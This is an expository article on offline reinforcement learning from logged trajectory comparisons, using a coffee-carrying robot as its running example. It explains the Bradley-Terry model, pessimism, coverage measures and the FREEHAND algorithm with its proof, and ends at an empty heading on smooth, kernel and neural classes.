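# Offline reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons with general function classes

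## Learning a policy from logged comparisons of trajectories

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that chooses how an agent should act from a fixed log of comparisons. Each entry in the log holds two complete runs of behaviour and one person's verdict on which run was better. The log contains no scores, and the learner can collect neither more runs nor more verdicts. (Reinforcement learning in general is the study of how to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total reward. "Offline" refers to the fixed log, "preference-based" to the comparisons that stand in for numerical rewards.)

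Both restrictions come from practice. Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn by trial and error, which is harmless in a simulator. But patients, students and customers are hard to simulate, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, and a learner's bad early decisions can hurt them. Learning from logs of ordinary operation avoids this risk. Those logs often lack step-by-step rewards, however. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, mention data sets that show only whether a patient recovered, whether a checker accepted a proof, or which of two finished trajectories a person liked better. Asking people for scores instead is difficult, because people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues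 (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

### Episodes, policies and returns

A robot carries a full cup of coffee across a room in three steps, walking or running at each step. Walking never spills the coffee, but running spills a full cup with probability 0.6, and nobody refills it. This is an episodic decision process with a set of states (cup full, cup spilled), a set of actions (walk, run), a number of steps H in each episode (here 3), a starting state (full) and dynamics, which are the probabilities of the next state given the current step, state and action. Each episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions, such as (full, run), (full, run), (spilled, walk).

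A trajectory's return is its total value to whoever judges the robot. Suppose a step that begins with a full cup is worth 1 point if the robot walks and 2 if it runs, and a step that begins with a spilled cup is worth 0. The trajectory above then has a return of 4.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its expected value is the average return over the trajectories it might produce. A robot that always walks gets 3. One that always runs gets 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 = 3.12, because the cup survives one run with probability 0.4 and two runs with probability 0.16. The best policy walks twice and then runs, for 4 points, since a spill on the last step comes too late to cost anything. (A real owner would object, but the arithmetic is easier this way.)

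That best policy is a Markov policy, meaning its action depends only on the current state and step. Some Markov policy is always optimal when the return is a sum of per-step rewards. But human verdicts on whole trajectories may not follow such a sum. Suppose the owner sometimes calls "hurry!" at the start, and wants a run on the last step in those episodes and a walk on the last step in all others. The call is part of the first state, but later states include only the cup. If the cup is full at step three in both a hurried and an unhurried episode, a Markov policy has to treat them alike. A history-dependent policy, whose action may use everything that has happened since the episode began, is needed to get both right.

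Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the return be any bounded function of the whole trajectory, so they search over history-dependent policies. They are motivated by language generation, where they cite a set of benchmarks whose metrics all score the entire trajectory. A return that is not a sum of per-step rewards does not always require a history-dependent policy. For example, Ren and Xie study an "all-success" return, the product of per-step rewards, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. After a failure, no later action can change the return, so a policy can act as if no failure had occurred without doing any worse.

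### What the log contains

The log holds N entries, each made of two trajectories and a label. The trajectories τ₀ and τ₁ are drawn independently from fixed distributions μ₀ and μ₁, respectively. The label o is 1 if the person preferred τ₁ and 0 if the person preferred τ₀. The two distributions might come from two versions of the robot's software, or from the same policy, as Ren and Xie assume.

To learn anything from the labels, one needs a model of how people choose. The standard one makes the choice depend on the difference in return and on nothing else:

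P(τ₁ preferred) = Φ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₀))

Here R is the true return, which the learner never sees, and Φ is the link function, an increasing function that turns a difference in return into a probability. The usual choice is the sigmoid, Φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the chance that one beats the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose each of two trajectories with equal returns half the time. They would prefer "walk, walk, run" (return 4) to three walks (return 3) about 73% of the time, and three runs with no spill early enough to count (return 6) to three walks about 95% of the time.

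The sigmoid implies that people almost never err when the difference in return is large. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability of the right choice at 95%. This probability still increases with the difference in return, so their model fits the framework of Zhan and colleagues, which allows any increasing Φ. The framework does not cover raters whose errors depend on something else, such as the length of the videos.

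Length is a concern because a trajectory, in the theory, is a whole episode. *SP3O* (2026) gives the example of autonomous driving, where a person would have to compare recordings that are hours long. Practical methods therefore tend to show people short segments. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame.

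### Fitting a reward function to the comparisons

The learner starts from a reward class, a set of candidate reward functions, for example all linear functions of some chosen features of a trajectory, or all neural networks of a given shape. Each candidate r assigns a return r(τ) to every trajectory and so, through Φ, a probability to every label in the log. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate that makes the observed labels most probable. In practice one maximises the logarithm of that probability, which turns a product over the N entries into a sum:

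log-likelihood of r = Σ log P(label n, if r were the true return)

Suppose the log contains ten comparisons of "walk, walk, run" against three walks, and people preferred the trajectory with the run in seven of them. If a candidate assigns that trajectory a return d higher than the other's, the log-likelihood is 7 log Φ(d) + 3 log(1 − Φ(d)). It peaks where Φ(d) = 0.7, which for the sigmoid means d = log(7/3), about 0.85. The true difference is 1, so the estimate from ten noisy labels is fairly close.

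The fit determines d but says nothing about the level of either return. Add 5 to the return of every trajectory and all differences stay the same, hence all probabilities, hence the likelihood. No amount of data can settle that constant. Luckily the constant is irrelevant to the choice of a policy, because it raises the expected value of every policy by the same 5 points. Christiano and colleagues simply rescaled their fitted rewards to average zero. (The fixed number of steps matters here. With episodes of varying length, a constant added to each *step* would favour long episodes, and the choice of policy could change.)

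Maximum likelihood can only select a reward function from the given class. If every candidate counts runs and ignores the cup, the learner won't learn that spilling is bad even from a million comparisons. Theorems therefore assume realizability, which means that the true reward function belongs to the class. When the learner must also estimate the dynamics, they assume the same of the true dynamics and their model class. A larger class makes realizability more plausible but leaves more candidates for the learner to rule out using the comparisons. The bracketing number, a measure of a class's size, quantifies this drawback.

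### Why the best-looking policy is often a bad one

In the offline setting, simply choosing the policy with the highest expected value under the fitted reward function can produce a very poor policy.

Suppose the robot in the log nearly always walked. In the only comparison where it ran at every step, it spilled the coffee immediately and had a return of 2, while the other trajectory walked three times and had a return of 3. The model gives the spilled trajectory a 27% chance of winning, and suppose it won. With one win and no losses, the likelihood keeps increasing as the fitted difference in returns grows. If the reward class is flexible enough to give each trajectory its own return, maximum likelihood assigns the spilled trajectory the highest return the class permits, so one mistaken comparison makes running from the first step look very good.

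*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) describes the general problem as a mismatch. Fitting makes the predicted returns accurate on trajectories like those in the log, but the learner needs accurate returns on the trajectories of the policy it is considering. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return makes the mismatch more serious, because it favours policies whose returns are overestimated.

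*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with numerical rewards and a single decision among 1,000 actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the log has 10,000 trials of it. Each of the other 999 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the log has one trial of each. About ten of those 999 trials will happen to give the reward, so those ten actions will have an average of 1, while the first action's average is almost certainly a little lower. A learner that picks the action with the best average will therefore nearly always pick one that gives the reward only 1% of the time.

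Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound that separates the effects of underestimates and overestimates. Underestimates do little harm as long as some good policy is not underestimated, but a large overestimate of any policy does harm. Such an overestimate is likely when there are many policies to choose from, because no log contains much information about most of them. Even the three-step robot has 32 deterministic Markov policies (one decision at the first step, and one for each of the two cup states at the next two steps), and a twenty-step version has about 550 billion.

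Christiano and colleagues saw something similar with fitted rewards. When they gathered all comparisons at the beginning of training, the resulting agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless repetitive rallies. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because their agent still had free access to the game and their method did nothing to discourage it from entering parts of the game that few comparisons covered.

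### Pessimism

The standard remedy is pessimism, which evaluates each policy under the least favourable model of the environment that is plausible given the data, then chooses the policy with the highest resulting value. In the example with 1,000 actions, one successful trial is compatible with a very low chance of success, but a 99% success rate over 10,000 trials is not, so a pessimistic learner chooses the first action, which was tried 10,000 times.

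A short argument shows what pessimism achieves. Let V(π) be the true expected value of a policy π, and let L(π) be a lower bound on it that the learner computes from the log. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and let π be any other policy. Then

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π) − L(π)

The first inequality holds because L(π̂) is at most V(π̂), and the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound. So the value of the learned policy π̂ falls short of V(π) by at most V(π) − L(π). This bound does not depend on the other policies, the 550 billion that the log gives no information about. The target policy π is often the optimal policy, but it can be any policy the log describes well, which helps when the optimal one does not appear in the data.

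With comparisons in place of rewards, the plausible accounts are the reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one does. In the earlier example, seven of the ten comparisons favoured "walk, walk, run". The best-fitting difference, 0.85, has a log-likelihood of −6.11, and a difference of zero has −6.93. If the learner keeps every candidate within 1 of the best, the least favourable one puts "walk, walk, run" slightly below three walks, so ten comparisons do not yet justify the run. With 700 favourable verdicts out of 1,000, every candidate kept under the same rule has a difference of at least 0.75. The slack of 1 is only for illustration, and a proof requires a carefully chosen value. FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, turns this idea into a planning method.

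Buckman and colleagues note that lowering every estimate by the same amount would not change the ranking of policies. The penalty has to be larger where the log contains less data.

### Two measures of coverage

The lower bound for the target policy is close to the true value only if the log contains enough of that policy's behavior. Two ratios measure this coverage, and smaller ratios mean better coverage.

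- Trajectory coverage is the largest value, over all trajectories τ, of (probability of τ under the target policy) / (probability of τ in the data).
- Step coverage is the largest value, over all steps h, states s and actions a, of (probability that the target policy is in s and takes a at step h) / (probability of the same event in the data).

For paired data, Zhan and colleagues use μ₀, the distribution of the first trajectory in each pair, as the data distribution. Both ratios equal 1 when the data come from the target policy. Both are infinite if the target policy takes an action at some step and state where that action has zero probability under the data distribution.

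Between those extremes, the two can differ greatly. Suppose there is no cup, so the robot has only one state, and it crosses a longer room in ten steps. In the log, the robot tossed a fair coin at each step to choose between walking and running. The target policy always runs. At each step, running has probability 1 under the target policy and 1/2 in the log, so step coverage is 2. Ten runs in a row have probability 1 under the target policy and (1/2)¹⁰ in the log, so trajectory coverage is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A log of 1,000 trajectories would contain about 500 runs at each step, but on average slightly less than one trajectory of ten runs. Jiang and Xie use a similar one-state, two-action problem to argue that a moderately large log should intuitively be enough, even though any method that relies on trajectory ratios needs a number of samples exponential in H.

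Step coverage never exceeds trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues explain that the probability of a state and action at a given step is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through them, and a ratio of two such sums cannot exceed the largest ratio between matching terms. Trajectory coverage, however, can exceed step coverage by any amount. Suppose a two-step log contains "run, walk" half the time and "walk, run" the other half, and the target policy runs twice. Running has probability 1/2 at each step in the log, so step coverage is 2. The log never contains "run, run", so trajectory coverage is infinite. Zhan and colleagues state a gap between C and Cᴴ, but trajectory coverage is also infinite in the example they use to prove it. Researchers disagree about which of the two ratios governs learning from comparisons of whole trajectories.

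Without pessimism, a guarantee generally needs good coverage of every policy the learner might pick, and sometimes no log can provide it. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different end point. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 end points, so however the data are collected, at least one of them has probability 1/1,024 or less. The policy that always reaches that end point has a ratio of at least 1,024.

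### From online experiments to offline guarantees

Before 2017, researchers had taught agents from human ratings and rankings, but largely in small problems or with rewards built from hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with neural networks, fitted the networks to human comparisons by maximum likelihood with the Bradley-Terry model, and trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. All of this training was online, meaning that the agent kept acting and people kept comparing its latest behaviour.

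Theory on preference-based learning was also mostly about the online setting, where the learner chooses what to try next. Zhan and colleagues know of only one earlier work with guarantees for the offline problem, by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, also from 2023. It combined maximum likelihood with pessimism, but it required known dynamics and a reward linear in known features. Its guarantees therefore didn't cover the neural network reward models that people had used in practice since 2017. Zhan and colleagues extended the guarantees to general reward classes and unknown dynamics, still requiring the log to cover the target policy.

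## FREEHAND: planning against the worst reward the comparisons allow

FREEHAND (from "offline reinforcement learning with human feedback"), by Zhan and colleagues, chooses a policy by its worst-case performance across all reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The basic version assumes that the dynamics are known and only the true reward is unknown, so the learner can calculate the expected value of any policy under any candidate reward function.

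The algorithm takes as input N logged comparisons, a reward class, a slack parameter ζ and a known reference distribution over trajectories. It has three steps.

1. Fit: find the reward function in the class with the highest log-likelihood on the log.
2. Keep: form the confidence set, which contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that maximum.
3. Plan: choose the policy π that maximises the smallest value, over all r in the confidence set, of E_π[r(τ)] − E_ref[r(τ)].

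Here E_π[r(τ)] and E_ref[r(τ)] are the average returns of π and the reference distribution if r were the true reward function. Their difference is the policy's lead over the reference, and step 3 maximises the worst-case lead.

Step 2 lets the method handle general reward classes because a cut-off on the likelihood does not require a linear reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had used an ellipsoid around the fitted weights as their confidence set, which makes sense only if the reward is linear in known features. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later adopted the same steps as its general form of an offline preference-based algorithm. However, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is computationally hard in general, and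 *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes such confidence sets as intractable.

### An example with three routes

Suppose a robot can follow three routes, A, B and C, and always completes the route it picks, so each route is a single trajectory. Its owner compared A with B 100 times and preferred A 73 times, and compared C with A twice and preferred C both times. The reward class allows any returns between 0 and 3, the link function is the sigmoid σ, the slack is 2, and the reference is route B.

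Let a be the return of A minus that of B, and let d be the return of C minus that of A. The log-likelihood is

73 log σ(a) + 27 log σ(−a) + 2 log σ(d)

The sum of the first two terms peaks at a = log(73/27), about 0.99. The last term keeps growing with d, so maximum likelihood raises C to the ceiling of 3 and lowers B to the floor of 0. (Route A ends up at 0.98, slightly below the peak, because lowering A also increases d.) Two comparisons are therefore enough to make the fitted reward favour C by a wide margin.

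The highest log-likelihood is −58.58, so the confidence set contains every reward function that reaches −60.58. Four of its members matter here:

| Reward function | Lead of A over B | Lead of C over B | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.98 | 3.00 | −58.58 |
| Worst for A | 0.55 | 3.00 | −60.58 |
| Worst for C | 0.93 | 0.23 | −60.58 |
| Worst for a mixture of A and C | 0.70 | 0.70 | −60.58 |

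Lowering A's lead to 0.55 uses up all the slack, because 100 comparisons are evidence against a lower value. C is much easier to lower. It can drop to 0.70 below A and still win two comparisons out of two about 11% of the time. The worst-case leads are 0.55 for A, 0.23 for C and 0 for B, so a pessimist who must choose one route picks A.

FREEHAND's policies may randomise between routes. Taking A 84% of the time and C 16% of the time has a worst-case lead of 0.70, better than either route alone. Mixing helps because a different reward function is worst for each route. The one that is worst for A ranks C highest, so taking C some of the time raises the lead under that reward function.

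With enough evidence, the pessimistic method would choose C over A. If C had won 20 comparisons out of 20, for example, its worst-case lead would be about 2.3. More comparisons of A with B, however, would not correct maximum likelihood's choice of C. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many comparisons the log contains. In their four-action problem, the policy that is best under the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size, while the loss of their pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

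FREEHAND looks for the worst reward function separately for each policy. A learner could instead find the single reward function under which the best available policy earns least, and then follow any policy that is optimal for it. In the example, that reward function is in the last row of the table. A and C tie for best under it, so the learner could choose C even though C's worst-case lead is only 0.23. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) compares the two kinds of pessimism for learning from numerical rewards. In its example with two possible worlds, judging each action by its own worst case gives up a negligible amount in one world and avoids a loss of 1 in the other.

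### Why FREEHAND subtracts a reference

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of returns. For a single reward function, that level doesn't affect which policy is best. But FREEHAND compares policies by their worst-case returns, and the worst reward function for one policy may have a different level from the worst one for another.

For example, the reward class might contain two functions, and the log might contain unlimited comparisons between trajectories X and Y but none involving Z.

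| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under the first function | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Return under the second function | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Both functions put X one point above Y, so they fit the log equally well and both stay in the confidence set. Suppose the first is true. Without a reference, the worst-case returns are 1 for X, 0 for Y and 1.5 for Z, so the learner picks Z, which is actually the worst of the three. If it may randomise, it picks Z two-thirds of the time and still averages one point less than X. With Y as the reference, X has a lead of 1 under both functions and Z has a worst-case lead of −0.5, so the learner correctly picks X.

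Zhu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). A comparison depends only on the difference between the features, (0, 1), so it gives information about the second weight but not the first. The uncertainty about either action's value can therefore be arbitrarily large. Subtracting the second action's features from both removes the first weight from the calculation and makes the uncertainty moderate.

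Cheng and colleagues also subtracted a reference value in a 2022 algorithm for numerical rewards, but Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance superficial. Cheng and colleagues did so to get a form of robustness, while FREEHAND does so because a confidence set built from comparisons does not limit the return of a single trajectory.

In principle, any known distribution can be the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend μ₁, the distribution of the second trajectory in each logged pair. If μ₁ is not known exactly, an average over the logged trajectories can replace it, which they say adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Zhu and colleagues' similar rule of thumb is to subtract the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

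### The preference coverage coefficient

The guarantee for FREEHAND depends on how well the log covers the target policy, and Zhan and colleagues measure this with a coefficient that takes the reward class into account. For a candidate reward function r and two trajectories τ and τ′, let

e(τ, τ′) = [R(τ) − R(τ′)] − [r(τ) − r(τ′)]

where R is the true return. This is the amount by which r underestimates the advantage of τ over τ′. The preference coverage coefficient is

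C_r = the largest value, over all r in the class, of E[e(τ, τ′)] / √E[e(τ₀, τ₁)²]

or zero if that value is negative. In the numerator, τ comes from the target policy and τ′ from the reference distribution. In the denominator, τ₀ and τ₁ come from μ₀ and μ₁, like the pairs in the log. So the numerator is the error in the target's lead, and the denominator is the root mean squared error on logged pairs. If C_r is 3, a candidate that is off by 0.1 on typical logged pairs can underestimate the target's lead by at most 0.3.

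Zhan and colleagues note that their proofs also work if the denominator averages over the actual logged pairs, which makes the coefficient C_r easy to calculate for the three routes. C_r is at most 1.01 when the target is A and at most 7.2 when the target is C. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows with the square of C_r, so competing with C requires about 51 times as many comparisons, in the same proportions, as competing with A.

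Only underestimates count toward C_r, because its numerator has no absolute value. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose the *second* function is true, so Z is the best choice. The first function agrees with the truth on every logged pair but underestimates Z's lead over Y by 3 points, so C_r is infinite for Z. FREEHAND still picks X and loses 1.5 points, and more comparisons of X with Y would not help. Pessimism makes the learner avoid trajectories like Z whether they are good or bad.

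When the reference is μ₁, C_r is at most the square root of trajectory coverage, which is one reason to use a data distribution as the reference. To prove the bound, first note that the average of e is at most the square root of the average of e². The second trajectory comes from μ₁ under both the data and the target policy, so only the distribution of the first trajectory changes, from μ₀ to that of the target policy. This change multiplies the probability of each pair by at most the trajectory coverage, so the average of e² grows by at most the same factor.

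The coefficient can be far below this limit. In the ten-step room, where the logged robot tossed a coin at each step and the target policy always runs, trajectory coverage is 1,024, so C_r is at most 32. C_r is about 22.6 if the reward class contains every function of the trajectory, but only about 2.2 if the class is restricted to sums of per-step rewards.

The difference comes from the errors that each class permits. A function of the whole trajectory can be wrong about ten runs in a row and right about everything else, and a log that almost never contains ten runs in a row will hardly reveal it. A sum of per-step rewards that is wrong about ten runs has to be wrong about some of the individual steps, and half of the logged trajectories have a run at any given step. In terms of C_r squared, the gap is 511 against 5. (This log is a favourable one. Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds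 showing that a restriction to per-step rewards does not always help.)

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues rests on three assumptions. People choose according to the link function, the true reward function belongs to the class, and every function in the class gives returns between 0 and some maximum r_max. If the slack is a suitable constant times log(𝒩/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ

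V(target) − V(π̂) ≤ C_r κ √(c log(𝒩/δ) / N)

Here V is the true expected value, π̂ is FREEHAND's policy, c is a universal constant, and 𝒩 is the bracketing number of the class at precision 1/N. The link constant κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function on the range of possible return differences. For the three routes, κ is about 22. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

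As with pessimism in general, only the target policy needs good coverage. Neither the algorithm nor the choice of slack depends on the target, so the bound holds for all target policies at once, each with its own C_r.

One target deserves special attention, namely the reference itself. When τ and τ′ come from the same distribution, the average of e is zero for every candidate, so C_r is zero and the whole bound vanishes:

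V(π̂) ≥ V(reference)

With μ₁ as the reference, FREEHAND does at least as well as the logged behaviour, even with a log of ten comparisons. The reference has a lead of zero over itself under every reward function, so the policy with the highest worst-case lead must have a worst-case lead of at least zero. The true reward function is one of the cases considered, so that policy's true lead is also at least zero. Copying the logged behaviour would also meet this lower bound, so meeting it is not evidence that FREEHAND has learned anything.

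The floor exists only if some policy can reproduce the reference distribution, which may be impossible if someone has filtered the log by outcome. Suppose the owner of the coffee-carrying robot kept only the recordings in which it ran three times without an early spill. Each of those trajectories has a return of 6, but the best policy averages only 4, because chance determines whether running causes a spill.

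### How the proof works

The proof follows the steps of the algorithm. It first shows that the confidence set contains the true reward function, and then that every other reward function in the set is close to the true one on trajectory pairs like those in the log. Finally, it shows that this closeness bounds the loss of the policy chosen by the max-min rule.

**The true reward function stays in the set.** FREEHAND would discard it only if another candidate explained the labels much better by chance. For a fixed candidate r, divide the probability that r gives to each observed label by the probability that the true reward function gives to it, and multiply these ratios over all N comparisons. The product averages exactly 1. For a single comparison, the average ratio is the sum over both labels of (true probability) × (r's probability) / (true probability), which is the sum of r's two probabilities,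 or 1. The comparisons are independent, so the average of the product is the product of these averages, which is also 1.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So the log-likelihood of r exceeds that of the truth by more than log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. Dividing the permitted failure probability equally among M candidates raises the threshold to log(M/δ). With 1,000 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the threshold is log(20,000), or about 9.9.

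That is much more slack than the three-route example used. A slack of 9.9 would reduce A's worst-case lead there from 0.55 to about 0.04. But a slack of 2 is too small to be safe. If C's true return were 1.5 below A's, C would still win both comparisons about 3% of the time, and the confidence set would then exclude the true reward.

For classes with infinitely many members, such as neural networks, the bracketing number 𝒩 replaces M. Each bracket has an upper function that lies above the predictions of every candidate inside it, so if no upper function fits the comparisons much better than the truth, no candidate does either. The two probabilities in an upper function can add up to more than 1, but by at most 1/N per comparison when the brackets have precision 1/N. Over N comparisons, the average of the product is therefore at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is less than e. A slack of log(𝒩/δ) +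 1.7 is then enough to keep the truth in the set with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

**Similar likelihoods mean similar predictions.** The confidence set would be of little use if it also contained candidates with very different predictions. To exclude this, the proof looks at the square root of the likelihood ratio. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and a candidate predicts 50%. For one comparison, the average of the square root of the ratio is

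√(0.73 × 0.5) + √(0.27 × 0.5) ≈ 0.972

which is below 1, whereas the average of the ratio itself was exactly 1. Over 100 comparisons the average falls to about 0.06, and over 1,000 to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. To stay within 2 of the truth's log-likelihood, the candidate needs a square root of at least e⁻¹, about 0.37. By Markov's inequality again, the probability of this is at most about 15% after 100 comparisons and less than one in a trillion after 1,000.

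In general, the average falls short of 1 by at least one-eighth of the squared distance between the candidate's predictions and the true probabilities, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences for the two labels. A candidate with a large average error on pairs like those in the log therefore loses likelihood at a steady rate. A union bound over brackets then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, every candidate in the confidence set has a mean squared prediction error of at most a constant times log(𝒩/δ)/N.

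Zhan and colleagues took this step from earlier work on learning in problems where the agent sees only part of the state. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proved both likelihood properties for such problems, rounding each model parameter up to a grid instead of using brackets. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) restated them with bracketing numbers. Liu and colleagues were studying online learning, so their algorithm plans with the most favourable model in the confidence set, which sends the agent to places it knows little about. FREEHAND builds the same kind of set but plans with the least favourable member, because it cannot collect new data.

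**Similar predictions mean similar differences in return.** What matters for planning is returns, so the proof has to undo the link function. By the mean value theorem, the difference between Φ(x) and Φ(y) equals x − y times the slope of Φ at some point between them. That slope is at least 1/κ, so

|x − y| ≤ κ |Φ(x) − Φ(y)|

Over the logged pairs, the mean squared error between the candidate's return differences and the true ones is at most κ² times the bound on the prediction error. This step of the proof requires bounded returns because the sigmoid is almost flat for large differences. Without a limit on returns, two candidates could give nearly the same predictions even if their returns differ greatly.

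**Only the target policy's error remains.** The short argument for pessimism given earlier now applies, with leads in place of values. Write lead(π) for the true lead of π over the reference and L(π) for its worst-case lead over the confidence set, which is a valid lower bound because the truth is in the set. The true value of the reference cancels between the two policies, so

V(target) − V(π̂) ≤ lead(target) − L(target)

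The right-hand side is the amount by which the candidate that is worst for the target underestimates the target's lead. By the definition of C_r, this amount is at most C_r times that candidate's root mean squared error on logged pairs. The previous step bounds that error by κ √(c log(𝒩/δ)/N), which gives the theorem.

A learner that maximises a lower bound therefore does worse than its target policy only if it underestimates that policy's value, as Jiang and Xie point out. A learner using plain maximum likelihood could also do worse by overestimating the value of the policy it selects. In the three-route example, that policy was C, the route with only two comparisons.

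## How the number of comparisons grows with the reward class

Solving FREEHAND's guarantee for N gives the number of comparisons that bring the learner within ε of the target policy. It is proportional to

C_r² κ² log(𝒩/δ) / ε²

C_r measures how well the logged data covers the target. The reward class also determines log 𝒩, which reflects how many distinct candidates the class contains, and κ, which depends on how far apart two returns can be. All three are easier to understand when the reward is linear, which is the case Zhu and colleagues solved first.

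### Linear rewards

In a linear class, each trajectory has d known features φ(τ), and its return is the weighted sum θ·φ(τ), so the learner only has to find the d weights in θ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer τ₁ to τ₀ is the sigmoid of θ·x, where x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀). Fitting the reward is therefore logistic regression on feature differences, as *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) points out.

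Zhu and colleagues first compute the maximum likelihood weights θ̂ and the matrix Σ, which is the average of x xᵀ over the logged pairs. Their confidence set contains all weights θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ radius²

This is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions in which logged pairs often differ and wide in directions in which they rarely do. If z is the average feature vector of a policy minus that of the reference, the policy's worst-case lead over the ellipsoid is

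θ̂·z − radius × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

The square root is the coverage term. Suppose the coffee robot's trajectories have two features, the number of runs and whether the cup spilled. Logged pairs always differ by one run, only one pair in 100 differs in spilling, and the two differences are unrelated. Then Σ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a policy that differs from the reference by one extra run, the coverage term is 1. For a policy that differs by avoiding one spill, it is 10, so the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons to estimate that policy's lead equally well. (If no logged pair differs in some direction, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which works because they assume a limit on the size of the weights.)

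The radius is proportional to κ √((d + log(1/δ))/N). Label noise moves the estimate in each of the d directions by a similar amount, so the squared errors add up to something proportional to d/N. The factor κ appears because a flat link function gives the likelihood a blunt peak, which the same noise can move further. The required number of comparisons is therefore of order

(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) κ² (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

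The growth with d is unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues prove that for d above 6 and a large enough log, every method has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/N) on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ. This lower bound does not contain κ, so it leaves open whether κ² is necessary. (For trajectories, their printed formula for 1/κ lacks its growing exponential. This must be a slip, since the formula gives a slope above 1/4, the steepest the sigmoid ever gets.)

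### Bracketing numbers

A general reward class has no weight vector to build a confidence ellipsoid around, so FREEHAND's proof relies on the number of candidate reward functions instead. With M candidates, the slack needs to be only log(M/δ).

For an infinite class, the proof counts groups of similar candidates. An ε-bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, each of which assigns a number to each of the two possible labels of every trajectory pair. For every pair, the gaps between the two functions on the two labels add up to at most ε. A candidate belongs to the bracket if its predicted probabilities always lie between the two functions. The bracketing number 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain the whole class.

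Brackets enclose preference probabilities rather than returns. Two reward functions that differ by a constant predict the same probabilities, so they fit in the same bracket. Two reward functions that disagree about how much better one trajectory is than another can also share a bracket, if both predict that the better trajectory will almost certainly be preferred.

For a finite class of M candidates, each candidate can be its own bracket, so log 𝒩 is at most log M. This bound is 6.9 for a thousand candidates and 13.8 for a million.

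For linear rewards, suppose the feature vectors have length at most R and the weights at most B. Moving the weights by a distance s changes each return by at most Rs, and hence each difference in return by at most 2Rs. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so each predicted probability changes by at most Rs/2. With s = ε/(2R), the change is at most ε/4, and a bracket of total width ε around one set of weights contains all candidates within distance s of it. A d-dimensional ball of radius B needs at most (1 + 2B/s)^d balls of radius s to cover it, so

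log 𝒩(ε) ≤ d log(1 + 4BR/ε)

Zhan and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, d log(BR/ε), with slightly different constants. The number of brackets is exponential in d, but it affects the sample size only through its logarithm.

FREEHAND uses brackets of precision 1/N. With d = 10, BR = 3 and 10,000 comparisons, log 𝒩 is at most about 117, whereas the analysis of Zhu and colleagues has d = 10 in its place. Apart from this logarithmic factor, the general bound recovers the linear one. The error in the target's lead is the inner product of z and the error in the weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the lead is at most √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) times the root mean squared error on the logged pairs. So C_r, computed on those pairs, is never larger than the linear coverage term.

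### Smooth, kernel and neural classes

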